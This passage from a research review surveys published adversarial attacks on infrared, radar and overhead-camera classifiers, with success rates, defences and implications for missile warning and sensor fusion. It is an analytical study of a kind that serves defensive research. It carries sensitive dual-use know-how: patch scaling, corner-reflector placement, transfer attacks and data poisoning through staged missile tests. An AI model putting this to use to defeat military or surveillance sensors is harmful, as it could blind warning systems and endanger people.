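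Without such access, the attacker depends on transfer. Curves that fooled YOLOv3 in digital tests fooled five other detectors only 4 to 30 percent of the time, and the blocks did so 20 to 59 percent of the time. Blocks that Hu and colleagues designed against four detectors at once fooled two others 71 and 79 percent of the time. An attacker with several good substitutes for the target model is therefore much more likely to succeed than one with a single substitute.

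Three of the teams also tried defences, again digitally:

| Attack | Defence | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating patches | Smoothing the image | 94% | 86% |
| Insulating patches | Adding random noise | 94% | 79% |
| Insulating patches | Adversarial training | 94% | 65% |
| Blocks | Training with random blocks | 49% | 15% |
| Curves | Training with random curves | 95% | 40% |
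| Curves | Filling in the altered area | 95% | 48% |

Retraining helped most. It usually lowers a detector's accuracy on normal images, but it didn't in the tests with blocks and curves. However, the test sets were small and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. The result for filling in the altered area, a form of patch removal, is less encouraging than it looks, because Hu and Shi gave the program the exact location of the curves, which a real defence would have to find first.

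*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) describes a defence that combines adversarial training with a model of how objects give off heat.

### The effect of the threshold

The success rates reported for earlier attacks depend heavily on the detector's confidence threshold. Scores run from 0 to 1, and if the threshold is high, an attack can succeed by lowering the score only slightly. Yong and colleagues repeated one of these attacks and found that it succeeded about 95 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10 percent of the time at 0.6. The attack made the detector less confident, but at the lower threshold the detector still found people most of the time.

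Their own attack lowers scores further, but it is still sensitive to the threshold. In the outdoor test, a person with the patch walked from 45 metres away to 15 metres. The table shows how often the detector failed to report that person:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

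At the lowest threshold, the detector still found the person about nine times out of ten, even at long range. Operators could therefore make this attack less effective by lowering the threshold, but the walking test didn't measure how many false alarms that would add.

The bulb board figures are changes in average precision, so they aren't comparable with the later success rates. Average precision depends on whether real objects score higher than false detections, so an attack that lowered every score equally wouldn't change it. In digital tests, the new attack sharply lowered YOLOv3's scores, but the detector's average precision fell only from 1.0 to 0.91. Average precision for two other detectors fell to 0.30 and 0.21.

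Distance had opposite effects in different experiments. Yong and colleagues' patch worked better from far away, which they attribute to the detector picking up more of the person's details at close range. Wei and colleagues' insulating patches worked 95 percent of the time at 4 metres but 77 percent at 6. Neither trend can continue to the distance at which the target becomes a point source, because these attacks work through the shape of a hot or cold area. Wei and colleagues expect theirs to keep working only as long as the camera captures the whole shape. When an object fills one pixel, the camera cannot record any shape, so an attacker could change only the object's brightness, how that brightness varies over time, or its apparent path.

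Retraining on images that included the learned shapes made YOLOv3 and one other detector clearly more robust to them, but did little for a third, two-stage detector. Retraining on rectangles, triangles, stars and other simple shapes instead didn't stop the attack.

### Changing one object into another

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns of near-infrared light onto traffic signs to make classifiers give a particular wrong answer. Near-infrared light is just outside the range people can see, but many ordinary camera chips record it when it reflects off a surface, unless a filter blocks it. The attack therefore works on ordinary cameras without such filters but not on thermal cameras.

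The researchers tried to make speed-limit signs look like lower or higher limits and to make stop signs look like speed limits. They also tried to cause any error and to hide signs completely. They tested ten patterns for each aim, with the camera about 4 metres down the road from the sign. Every pattern worked indoors, and 80 to 100 percent worked outdoors, depending on the aim. The attack succeeded in 80 to 99 percent of video frames filmed from a car that started 30 metres away and drove at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Digital examples built on one classifier fooled others of different designs 56 to 77 percent of the time. Bright surroundings weakened the attack because the projected light made up less of the light the camera recorded.

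Existing defences did poorly, so the team designed a detection method that divides the image into regions to find signs with projected patterns. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered inputs it detects with the share of its flags that are correct, was as high as 99 percent. If both shares are 99 percent in a test with equal numbers of altered and normal inputs, the method wrongly flags about 1 percent of the normal ones. In the earlier example, that rate meant 30 false alarms a month. If real attacks were rare, almost every flag would be wrong. The method is also specific to traffic signs, and its best score does not show how well it would work on another kind of sensor.

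### Hidden objects and invented ones

Seven of these studies report results for an attack on an infrared or near-infrared system: the early digital attack on a target detector, the five physical attacks on pedestrian detectors, and the projection onto traffic signs. In missile-warning terms, all seven tested masking attacks, which hide objects, and none tested a triggering attack that makes a detector report an object in an empty scene.

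Most of the researchers tested hiding attacks because they were interested in people who want to avoid surveillance or in cars that fail to notice a pedestrian. The absence of triggering attacks from their work therefore doesn't show that such attacks are harder. Zimmer and colleagues came closest to one by making a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another, which still required a real sign. The equivalent mistake in missile warning would be to take a real but harmless event, such as a scheduled space launch, for an attack.

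## Laboratory attacks on radar classifiers

Warming or insulating an object barely changes its radar echo, so an attacker has to change how the object reflects the signal or transmit another signal that reaches the radar with the echo. These attacks matter for missile warning because radar is usually the second sensor in dual phenomenology.

### Three kinds of radar data

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), usually carried on an aircraft or satellite, builds a detailed image of the ground by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path. People find SAR images hard to read, so they tend to rely on software to interpret them.

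A range profile shows how strong the echo is at each distance along the radar's line of sight. An aircraft seen from the front might produce one peak for its nose and others for its wings and tail. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising targets through jamming, describes the range profile as a compact, one-dimensional record that a radar can obtain faster than a SAR image.

Micro-Doppler data record movement within an object. Anything that moves towards or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the echo. If an object spins or wobbles, its parts move at different speeds and each adds its own shift. A classifier can process a plot of these shifts over time like any other image.

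Most of the published attacks concern SAR, but early-warning radars stand at fixed sites and point upward, so they don't make SAR images of vehicles on the ground. Range profiles and micro-Doppler are closer to what a radar could record of a missile in flight. They are mainly useful in missile defence, for telling warheads from decoys. They matter less for warning, because a series of positions and speeds can show that an object is on a ballistic path.

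### MSTAR, the dataset behind most of the results

Most of the SAR research uses one public dataset, MSTAR, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 papers on attacks against radar-image classifiers, 13 of which used MSTAR.

The dataset is small. The counts in *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) add up to about 7,400 images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. All the images of one type show the same physical scene from different angles. Researchers often split the images at random into training and test sets, so many test images closely resemble training images. Classifiers tested this way score 96 to almost 100 percent, which is probably a poor guide to how they would do on a new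 scene.

Radar classifiers may also learn to rely on the background instead of the target. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) mapped which parts of an image most influenced a network and found that it relied more on the ground around the vehicle than on the vehicle. An attack that works by disturbing this background might fail against a classifier trained on many different scenes.

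### From edited pixels to simulated reflectors

The early attacks treated SAR images as greyscale photographs and used methods from ordinary image research. *SRAW-Attack* compares eight existing attacks of this kind on eight networks trained on MSTAR. When the attacker had full knowledge of each network, the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues succeeded 70 percent of the time on average, and the best of the eight 74 percent.

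Edits like these would be very hard to produce with a real signal, because a radar computes each pixel of a SAR image from many echoes. To brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, an attacker would have to alter the returned signal consistently throughout the sensor's pass.

The new attack in the same paper warps the image slightly, shifting the background more than the vehicle. Its success rate averaged 79 percent across the eight networks and ranged from 71 to 86 percent. The team concedes that doing this to a real radar "remains challenging" and mentions deceptive jamming as a possible way to do it.

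Results also depend on the type of network. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack fooled eight convolutional networks, the long-established design for images, 60 to 83 percent of the time. It fooled two transformers, a newer design, only 15 and 31 percent of the time. But transformers aren't robust in general, since the warping attack succeeded 81 and 86 percent of the time against two transformers of the same kinds.

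*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack designed with jamming in mind. All three researchers had earlier worked on the warping attack. They used a dataset of almost 40,000 ships at sea and attacked a version of YOLO, the family of detectors used in many of the infrared experiments. The detector had to find ships but not classify them. The attack darkens the area around a ship by an amount that depends on its original brightness. On 100 test images, the share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4 to 41 percent, and false detections rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image.

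The false detections are interesting because the infrared attacks only tried to hide or relabel objects, but they are weak evidence for a triggering attack. The patch was always on or near a real ship, and nobody tried to make a ship appear in empty sea. One misplaced box around a real ship can also count as both a miss and a false detection.

This test was also purely digital. A real jammer would have to transmit a signal that cancels part of the ship's echo, which is harder than adding noise. The paper proposes transmitting such a signal but doesn't simulate it.

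Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attack that uses corner reflectors, metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar signal back the way it came and create a bright spot in the image. Their program calculates how each reflector would look from many directions, processes the simulated echo as a SAR system would, and adds the result to a real MSTAR image. It then searches for an arrangement of reflectors that misleads the classifier as often as possible across these views.

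Against a small network designed for SAR, four reflectors succeeded 69.1 percent of the time and eight succeeded 82.2 percent of the time. Four reflectors placed at random succeeded 7.4 percent of the time, so calculating the placement mattered much more than it did for the warm and cool blocks in the infrared tests.

Earlier reflector simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues found that a single reflector fooled the network up to 99.2 percent of the time when they calculated its position for one known angle and tested it at that angle. When the angle could be off by up to 45 degrees, the rate fell to 47.3 percent. The very high success rates in some earlier papers therefore probably overstate what an attacker could do without knowing where the radar would pass.

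| Attack | Data | What the researchers altered | White-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight existing attacks | MSTAR | Pixel values | 74% success |
| Warping | MSTAR | Position of parts of the image | 79% success |
| Attenuation patch | Ships at sea | Brightness around the ship | Misses up from 4% to 41% |
| Four reflectors | MSTAR | Simulated echoes, added to real images | 69% success |

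Even the reflector simulation leaves out signals that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumes that the attacker can place every reflector precisely and has good estimates of the radar's specifications.

Nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system, according to Lemeire and colleagues. Researchers nevertheless call many of these attacks "physical". Ruan and colleagues prefer "pseudo-physical", because most of the attacks apply the physics of reflection to a finished image and leave out the process that forms it. (These judgements concern SAR. They don't cover other radars, such as those in cars.)

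### Defending SAR classifiers

The warping paper tested three defences on one network. Without a defence, the warping attack succeeded 82 percent of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 63 percent. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, reduced it only to 80 percent, and compressing the image reduced it to 79 percent. Compression reduced the success rate of one of the older attacks from 78 to 40 percent. It tends to remove fine noise, but it does not undo warping.

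Another option is to detect altered images and reject them. *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) describes a method that first checks each image's frequency content (its mix of fine and coarse detail), then passes the remaining images to two classifiers, one with adversarial training and one without. They report detecting at least 95.73 percent of adversarial examples. But like the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated, this one might fail against an attacker who knows about it.

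Gao and colleagues also point out that detection gets worse as the alterations get smaller, and that a detector can't recover the correct classification. A warning crew that received a flagged radar event would know that something might be wrong with the data, but not whether a missile was there.

### Range profiles

There is much less research on range profiles. Gao and colleagues found only four papers on attacks. Three used data on the same three types of aircraft, and the fourth converted MSTAR images into range profiles. In one example, a network misclassified an altered profile of an An-26 transport aircraft as a Yak-42 airliner.

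The range profiles in the review's examples have about 250 values each. In the earlier toy example, an attacker could shift the score by about 0.32 with 250 inputs, compared with 0.1 for a 25-pixel patch and 2.0 for a 10,000-pixel image. By this crude measure, an attacker can shift the score more with a range profile than with a point source, but much less than with a large image.

Some of the attacks alter the value at every distance in the radar profile, which is easy on a computer but hard to reproduce in a signal. One concentrates its changes on a few distances and is meant to work with a jammer. It would be easier to carry out, but it doesn't allow for how the profile changes when the object turns or moves. Gao and colleagues conclude that radar attacks in general still lack a reliable physical method.

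They also doubt that the white-box assumption suits radar, because opponents have little access to each other's systems. Black-box attacks take longer to compute, but they can work. The review describes one that fooled SAR classifiers more than 60 percent of the time without any of the original training images.

An attacker might not need an adversarial example. As *JointHRRP-Net* explains, ordinary jamming already makes recognition worse by adding false peaks and noise to a range profile. Most range-profile classifiers assume clean or only slightly corrupted data.

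As of 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no defence designed for range profiles. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong test how vulnerable a small network is to white-box and transfer attacks, then propose a range-profile defence for small networks.

### Micro-Doppler

The micro-Doppler attacks concern people rather than missiles. In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) used 1,752 recordings from a real radar of people doing six activities, such as walking, falling or picking up an object. They applied the attack to the recordings afterwards, by computer. The two networks they trained, which had different designs, classified 86 and 89 percent of normal test recordings correctly. Under a repeated white-box attack, both misclassified every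 recording.

The examples also transferred, with those built on either network cutting the other's accuracy to about 40 percent. However, both networks were trained on the same data, which an outside attacker would not normally have.

Even without an attack, accuracy fell to 76 and 77 percent when the researchers shifted each recording in time by the worst amount they could find, always a fraction of a second. The networks also tended to report walking whenever the frequencies suggested steady movement, even if the rest of the pattern came from someone picking up an object. They had learned to rely more on overall speed than on the pattern of movement. A missile classifier could learn a similar shortcut if its training data contained one.

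The most successful defence changed the form of the data. The usual picture shows which speeds are present at each moment. The alternative shows how regularly each speed recurs and discards the exact timing. The table gives the accuracy of the two networks, A and B:

| Data format | Training | No attack (A / B) | White-box attack (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds at each moment | Ordinary | 86% / 89% | 0% / 0% |
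| Speeds at each moment | Adversarial | 79% / 84% | 20% / 40% |
| How regularly speeds recur | Ordinary | 88% / 85% | 58% / 27% |
| How regularly speeds recur | Adversarial | 87% / 87% | 81% / 80% |

With the new format and adversarial training combined, the networks lost only six or seven percentage points under attack and almost nothing without one. This is one of the best results for a defence against adversarial examples in radar. The defence may not work against an attack designed around the new format, or for an event that happens only once and so has no rhythm to measure.

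More recently, researchers have tried to make attacks transfer better between models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition*, Yang and Yang (2026) tested a targeted black-box attack on seven types of network that recognise people by how they walk. The attack improved on the next-best method by about 7 percent on one dataset and 4 percent on another.

### Warheads and decoys

Researchers train networks to tell warheads from decoys. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review methods for recognising ballistic missiles by radar, including deep learning. *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM* (Yang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) describes a classifier for warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. Its inputs are pictures of how the frequencies in an echo change over time, much like the micro-Doppler pictures of people. All the data came from simulations.

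The classifier was more precise than three older networks at various levels of random noise. There seems to be no published adversarial attack on this classifier or on any other that separates warheads from decoys. Since this one combines a standard image network with a conventional classifier and works on the same general kind of picture, I would be surprised if a white-box digital attack failed against it. None of these experiments shows whether anyone could produce the same effect with a real object in space.

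The experiment closest to missile warning comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), Goodwin, Brown and colleagues simulated radar images of 715 objects in four shapes: cones, cylinders, cylinders with a dome, and hourglasses. Some of these shapes resemble parts of a missile, but the simulated radar was on an aircraft circling the object, which is very different from a warning radar tracking a missile.

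The researchers' basic network classified 89.6 percent of the images correctly. The smallest change that fooled it averaged about 2.0 percent of the image's size, measured as Euclidean length. The best defence combined adversarial training with a method that teaches the network to represent similar objects in similar ways. It raised that average to about 2.2 percent and lowered accuracy to 88.9 percent. The gain was smaller than its reported margin of error, so the defence may not have helped.

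The report's remarks on missile defence are probably more important than its numbers. A country that tests missiles decides what foreign radars can observe during the tests. It may therefore have a good idea of what is in the other side's training data, which would help it build a substitute model for a transfer attack. It could also stage tests to plant misleading examples in that data. This is called data poisoning, and it corrupts the classifier during training instead of altering an input later.

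The same country designs both the warheads and the decoys, so it has more control over their radar echoes than the owner of a parked tank has over its SAR image. But Goodwin and colleagues point out that the usual attack methods make slight changes across the whole radar signal that may not match any physical feature someone could add to an object. They planned instead to generate realistic changes to an object's structure and train their classifiers on those.

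## Outdoor tests against overhead cameras

Printed patterns are much easier to test than altered radar echoes, so researchers have tested attacks on ordinary cameras outdoors, filming from above. Most of these tests use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern placed on or beside an object to make a detector miss or misidentify it. The targets are cars and aircraft on the ground, not missiles, but the tests show how much of an attack's effect remains when a pattern designed on a computer is printed and viewed by a distant sensor.

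The broadest military assessment of such attacks is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department. In its scenario, one side searches for a rival's valuable asset with cameras, SAR and intercepted signals. Software screens the data, and people review only what the software reports. The researchers examine whether the rival, which they assume has to use a physical attack, could stop the software from reporting the asset. Later work changes parts of this assessment.

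### What secrecy is worth

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the target model. They trained a small network on a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 73 percent of test images correctly. They then attacked it digitally with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, giving the attacker five different amounts of information:

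| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to 18 percent, a little above the 10 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers blurred that attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent.

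Keeping a model secret may protect it more in practice than it did here. The researchers suggest that the attacker's substitute model may have been very similar to the target because the photographs in this collection are so alike.

They also tried two defences. One was to split the training data among several models and keep the spares in reserve in case an opponent stole the first. But each of three such models had less data to learn from, and the attacker with no information cut their accuracy to 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. The other defence was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before classification, which made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

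### A Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor test, the team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The attack was white-box and targeted three detectors trained on satellite, aircraft and drone images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes what appears to be the same test in more technical detail.

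Before the flight, the researchers tested the patches by pasting them digitally into existing images. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision described earlier, calculated for each class of object and then averaged over the classes. A detection counts as correct only if both the box's position and the class are right, and a perfect detector scores 100 percent. With the larger of two patches, the score of the detector trained on aircraft images fell from 45 percent to 0, and that of the detector trained on drone images of a Humvee fell from 71 percent to 2. A random pattern of the same size lowered the first detector's score to 27 percent and did not change the second's.

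Despite its near-zero mAP, the Humvee detector still found most of the vehicles. Its average recall, a measure of how many of the real objects it finds, fell only from 77 to 73 percent. But the digital patch also made it report many vehicles that were not there, so against this detector the patch worked much better as a triggering attack than as a masking attack.

The two accounts of the outdoor tests differ, but in both, the patches failed to hide the Jeep from the detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches confused the detectors until the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. In their example frames from about that height, the detectors marked the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. They were looking for false detections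 on the patch and undetected objects around it, so they probably didn't count a badly placed box as a success.

The patches still worked after printing. When the researchers photographed them up close with a phone, the detector reported several objects that weren't there, but it reported none in a photograph of a blank wall. In a phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached, the patches caused no false detections, which suggests that the change in scale or lighting had already made them ineffective.

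Hartnett and colleagues think scale was the main problem. One of their patches was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so it would be 48 metres wide at full scale. They printed it on a sheet 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide, about a fortieth of that size. In a separate digital test, shrinking either a patch or the image around it to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to remove the effect. They had designed one patch to work at half to double its normal size, but it did no better.

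From this, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft observe. That would limit the method to stationary targets. They also calculate that repeated looks would expose a moving vehicle even if the attack nearly always worked.

The test also put the defender at a disadvantage. None of the detectors had a class for Jeeps, and the one trained on satellite images often classified the Jeep as a building. That detector had a mean average precision of only 5 percent on its own test images before any attack. The researchers trained each model for at most eight hours and tried only one method of designing patches. They argue that many real users would also have to rely on lightly adapted public models, which is plausible for a small drone unit but less so for a national warning system.

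### Patches that worked from higher up

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success from greater heights. They printed patches for three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. One design was a sheet for the roof, and the other was three strips laid on the ground around the car, so the driver could park between them.

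The attack was white-box, against a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images of cars. The researchers compared the detector's average score for each car with and without the patch:

| Patch | Size | Height | Fall in the car's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, side street | 1.2 × 0.8 m | 40 m | 66–80% |
| Around the car, side street | Three strips, 3.2 × 0.2 m each | 40 m | 25–57% |
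| On the roof, car park | 1.2 × 0.8 m | 60 m | 25–79% |

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold, commonly 0.5. If a car normally scores 0.9, a 25 percent drop leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still reports it. An 80 percent drop leaves it at 0.18, which is too low to be reported.

Some of the fall in scores may have come from covering part of the roof rather than from the calculated pattern. The outdoor tests compared cars with patches to cars without, so they don't separate the two effects. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 29 percent in the side street and 51 percent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 percent for the calculated patterns.

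In digital tests, the strips around the car lowered scores more than the roof patch did, but outdoors the roof patch worked better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small placement errors or a change in viewing angle shift the strips relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

Woo and Lee also present outdoor results from the same two heights, but these are not from a second outdoor test. Their results table cites Du and colleagues and has the same scores and frame counts. Their digital results are new and show again how much covering the roof can matter. A random roof pattern lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 20 percent and the calculated one lowered it to 6, so most of the drop came from having any pattern there at all.

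Aircraft are larger targets and so offer more room for a pattern. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, a Dutch study with co-authors from the country's defence ministry, digitally placed patches on parked aircraft in satellite and aerial images. They tested each configuration on 850 images against a random pattern of the same size:

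| Patch | Average precision, random pattern | Average precision, calculated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the aircraft, a fifth of its width and length | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| On the aircraft, a tenth of its width and length | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth of its width and length | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The smallest patch covered only about 1 percent of the box around the aircraft. A random pattern of that size had little effect, so nearly all of the patch's effect came from its calculated pattern. On an aircraft 40 metres long, the patch would be about 4 metres wide, far smaller than a football field, so RAND's estimate is probably too high for at least some targets and patch designs.

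Adhikari and colleagues did not try a printed patch on a real aircraft. They expected it to have a similar effect because they had varied the rotation, contrast and noise while designing it. The later desert test is a good reason to doubt this.

### Altitude, resolution or patch size

The successful roof patches were farther from the camera and slightly smaller than the sheets on the Jeep, so neither altitude nor print size alone can explain the disagreement.

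A better explanation is how closely the printed pattern's size matched the size used in its design. During design, Du and colleagues scaled their patterns to roughly the size the printed sheets would have in the image, with small variations. The desert team printed a pattern at about a fortieth of its intended size. A modest mismatch may weaken a patch without making it ineffective. When Adhikari and colleagues used their larger patch at half its intended width, it still lowered average precision by 23.6 percentage points more than a random pattern did, compared with about 47 points at its intended size.

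Resolution sets a further limit, which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured in a simulated city. They placed a printable pattern 2 metres wide on vehicle roofs and tested it on a model that labels each pixel of an image as vehicle, road and so on. An attack counted as a success if the model had found the vehicle before and then no longer marked it out accurately. With the camera looking almost straight down, the success rate fell steeply with height:

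| Height of the camera | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

These rates come from only 55 to 68 cases each and three vehicles, but the trend is clear. As the camera rises, each pixel covers more ground and blends more of the pattern together. With the simulated camera, a pixel covered about 3 centimetres from 20 metres up and about 8 centimetres from 60 metres, so the pattern shrank from roughly 70 pixels across to 24. In satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about seven pixels across. A camera with a longer lens could record the same detail from higher up, so height is hard to interpret without the resolution.

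The success rate also varied with viewing angle. Across all heights, it was 29 percent when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight down and zero when the camera was tilted by more than 60 degrees.

Another result from Shrestha and colleagues helps to explain why a patch might work in a familiar car park but fail in an unfamiliar desert. Using 24 images, they compared a single pattern meant for all vehicles and heights with patterns designed separately for each image. The single pattern succeeded in 42 percent of the images, while the separate patterns succeeded in all 24, even when limited to printable colours. Du and colleagues had designed their patches on several hundred images of the same street and car park where they later tested them, whereas the desert team had used public images of other places.

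The mismatch in scale probably explains much of the disagreement, and knowledge of the scene probably explains some of the rest. The evidence doesn't show more exactly how much each contributed, because the tests used different detectors and measures of success. The patches in the street and the car park were also meant to lower the detector's score for a car, while those in the desert were meant to cause errors of any kind.

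The type of model also makes a large difference. In the simulated city, the same pattern succeeded 77 percent of the time against one pixel-labelling model and about 2 percent of the time against another, neither of which had been used to design it. An uncalculated design of the same size succeeded 17 percent of the time against the first model. Against four ordinary object detectors, the calculated pattern beat the uncalculated one by less than 2 percentage points.

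Shrestha and colleagues also printed the pattern at a small scale and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances matching the simulated heights. None of 21 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent. The simulation had predicted 12 percent, so the result doesn't show that printing weakened the attack. The researchers state that the test doesn't establish how the pattern would perform on full-size vehicles outdoors.

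Researchers have also looked for physical attacks that need less knowledge of the detector or less contact with the target. *ColorFD* (2026) describes a black-box attack that uses patches of plain coloured paper, and its developers tested the attack in a controlled imaging setup. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues put patterns around the target instead of on it and report that the patterns transfer well between aerial detectors.

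A patch that fools a detector may still reveal the target. According to *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), earlier patches that hide people and aircraft are "trivial to detect" with a second model trained to look for patches. Of 24 new patches for hiding vehicles, most were easier to detect than the vehicles themselves. Two black-and-white ones mostly escaped detection because they looked so different from the patches the second model had learned from. However, when Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colourful, it lost much of its effect.

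### RAND's radar and audio tests

Zhang and colleagues tested their radar attack digitally rather than outdoors. They simulated the echo of a foot-wide corner reflector and added it to SAR images from a version of MSTAR that shows the vehicles within larger scenes. The detector had to find each vehicle and identify its type.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
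| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

A score of 57 percent is respectable for this task, since detectors of the same design score 40 to 60 percent on a standard set of photographs. The drop to 32 percent is large, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors almost eliminated it. The researchers also note that the reflector's bright spot might make someone look more closely.

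The recovery offers limited reassurance because the defenders knew what the attack looked like and the reflector was always in the same place. Such retraining might not protect against the calculated arrangements of several reflectors in Lemeire and colleagues' later simulation. Retraining also can't begin until someone notices the attack, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hardest when the attack causes misses.

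In their audio test, a system that recognises speakers by voice identified 82 percent of Mandarin recordings correctly. Accuracy fell to 70 percent under a well-known adversarial attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a small reduction in the recording's sampling rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech. Still, an attacker who can get the same result with static has little reason to compute an adversarial example.

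### How much risk hiding attacks pose

RAND concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, and camouflage or another ordinary trick is often cheaper and more effective. RAND added that combining different sensors would reduce the risk further.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. Optics cause fine patterns to be lost with distance, and the 2026 simulation showed the same loss with newer models. But the outdoor results from 40 and 60 metres show that a patch can work at heights where RAND's failed, if the attacker knows the detector and the location and scales the patch correctly. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a successful attack on some other detector.

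Zhang and colleagues also tested only masking attacks, so their conclusion covers only half of the question for missile warning. They left deception with false targets for future work, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. They suggest that the other side could defend against false targets by using them as examples for retraining. That could help an army that meets many decoys over several weeks, but not a warning crew that has minutes to judge a single event.

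This gap is serious because the desert team's patches caused false detections both digitally and in close-up photographs. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* describes a plan to test whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a model report a full car park.

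## Experiments on systems that combine two kinds of sensor

In 2021, a team designed objects that fooled two different sensors at once. Their result weakens one of RAND's reasons for thinking that hiding attacks pose a limited risk. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks worked on only one kind of sensor and "would likely be defeated by multisensor capabilities". That is probably true of the patches they tested, since a printed patch that fools a camera wouldn't fool a SAR system.

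Most of the evidence comes from research on driverless cars, which often combine cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Other experiments pair a visible-light camera with a thermal one. No one seems to have published such an experiment on an infrared satellite combined with a warning radar.

### Separate verdicts and merged data

Engineers can combine two sensors in two main ways. In late fusion, each sensor has its own classifier, and a rule or a person compares the results. In early fusion, a single model takes the data from both sensors and produces one result. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) use these terms in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars. Many systems fall between the two, processing each sensor's data separately at first and then merging the intermediate results.

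With separate verdicts, an attacker who invents an object for only one sensor gets nowhere if the rule requires both to agree, and anyone who looks at the verdicts can see that the sensors disagree. Merged data offer no such guarantee. Suppose that a model's score is 0.8 times the evidence from a camera plus 0.2 times the evidence from a radar, and that the threshold is 0.5. (The numbers are invented, and real models merge data in more complicated ways.)

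| Situation | Camera evidence | Radar evidence | Merged score | Object reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object, no attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Real object, attack on the camera | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | No |
| Real object, attack on the radar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Empty scene, attack on the camera | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | Yes |

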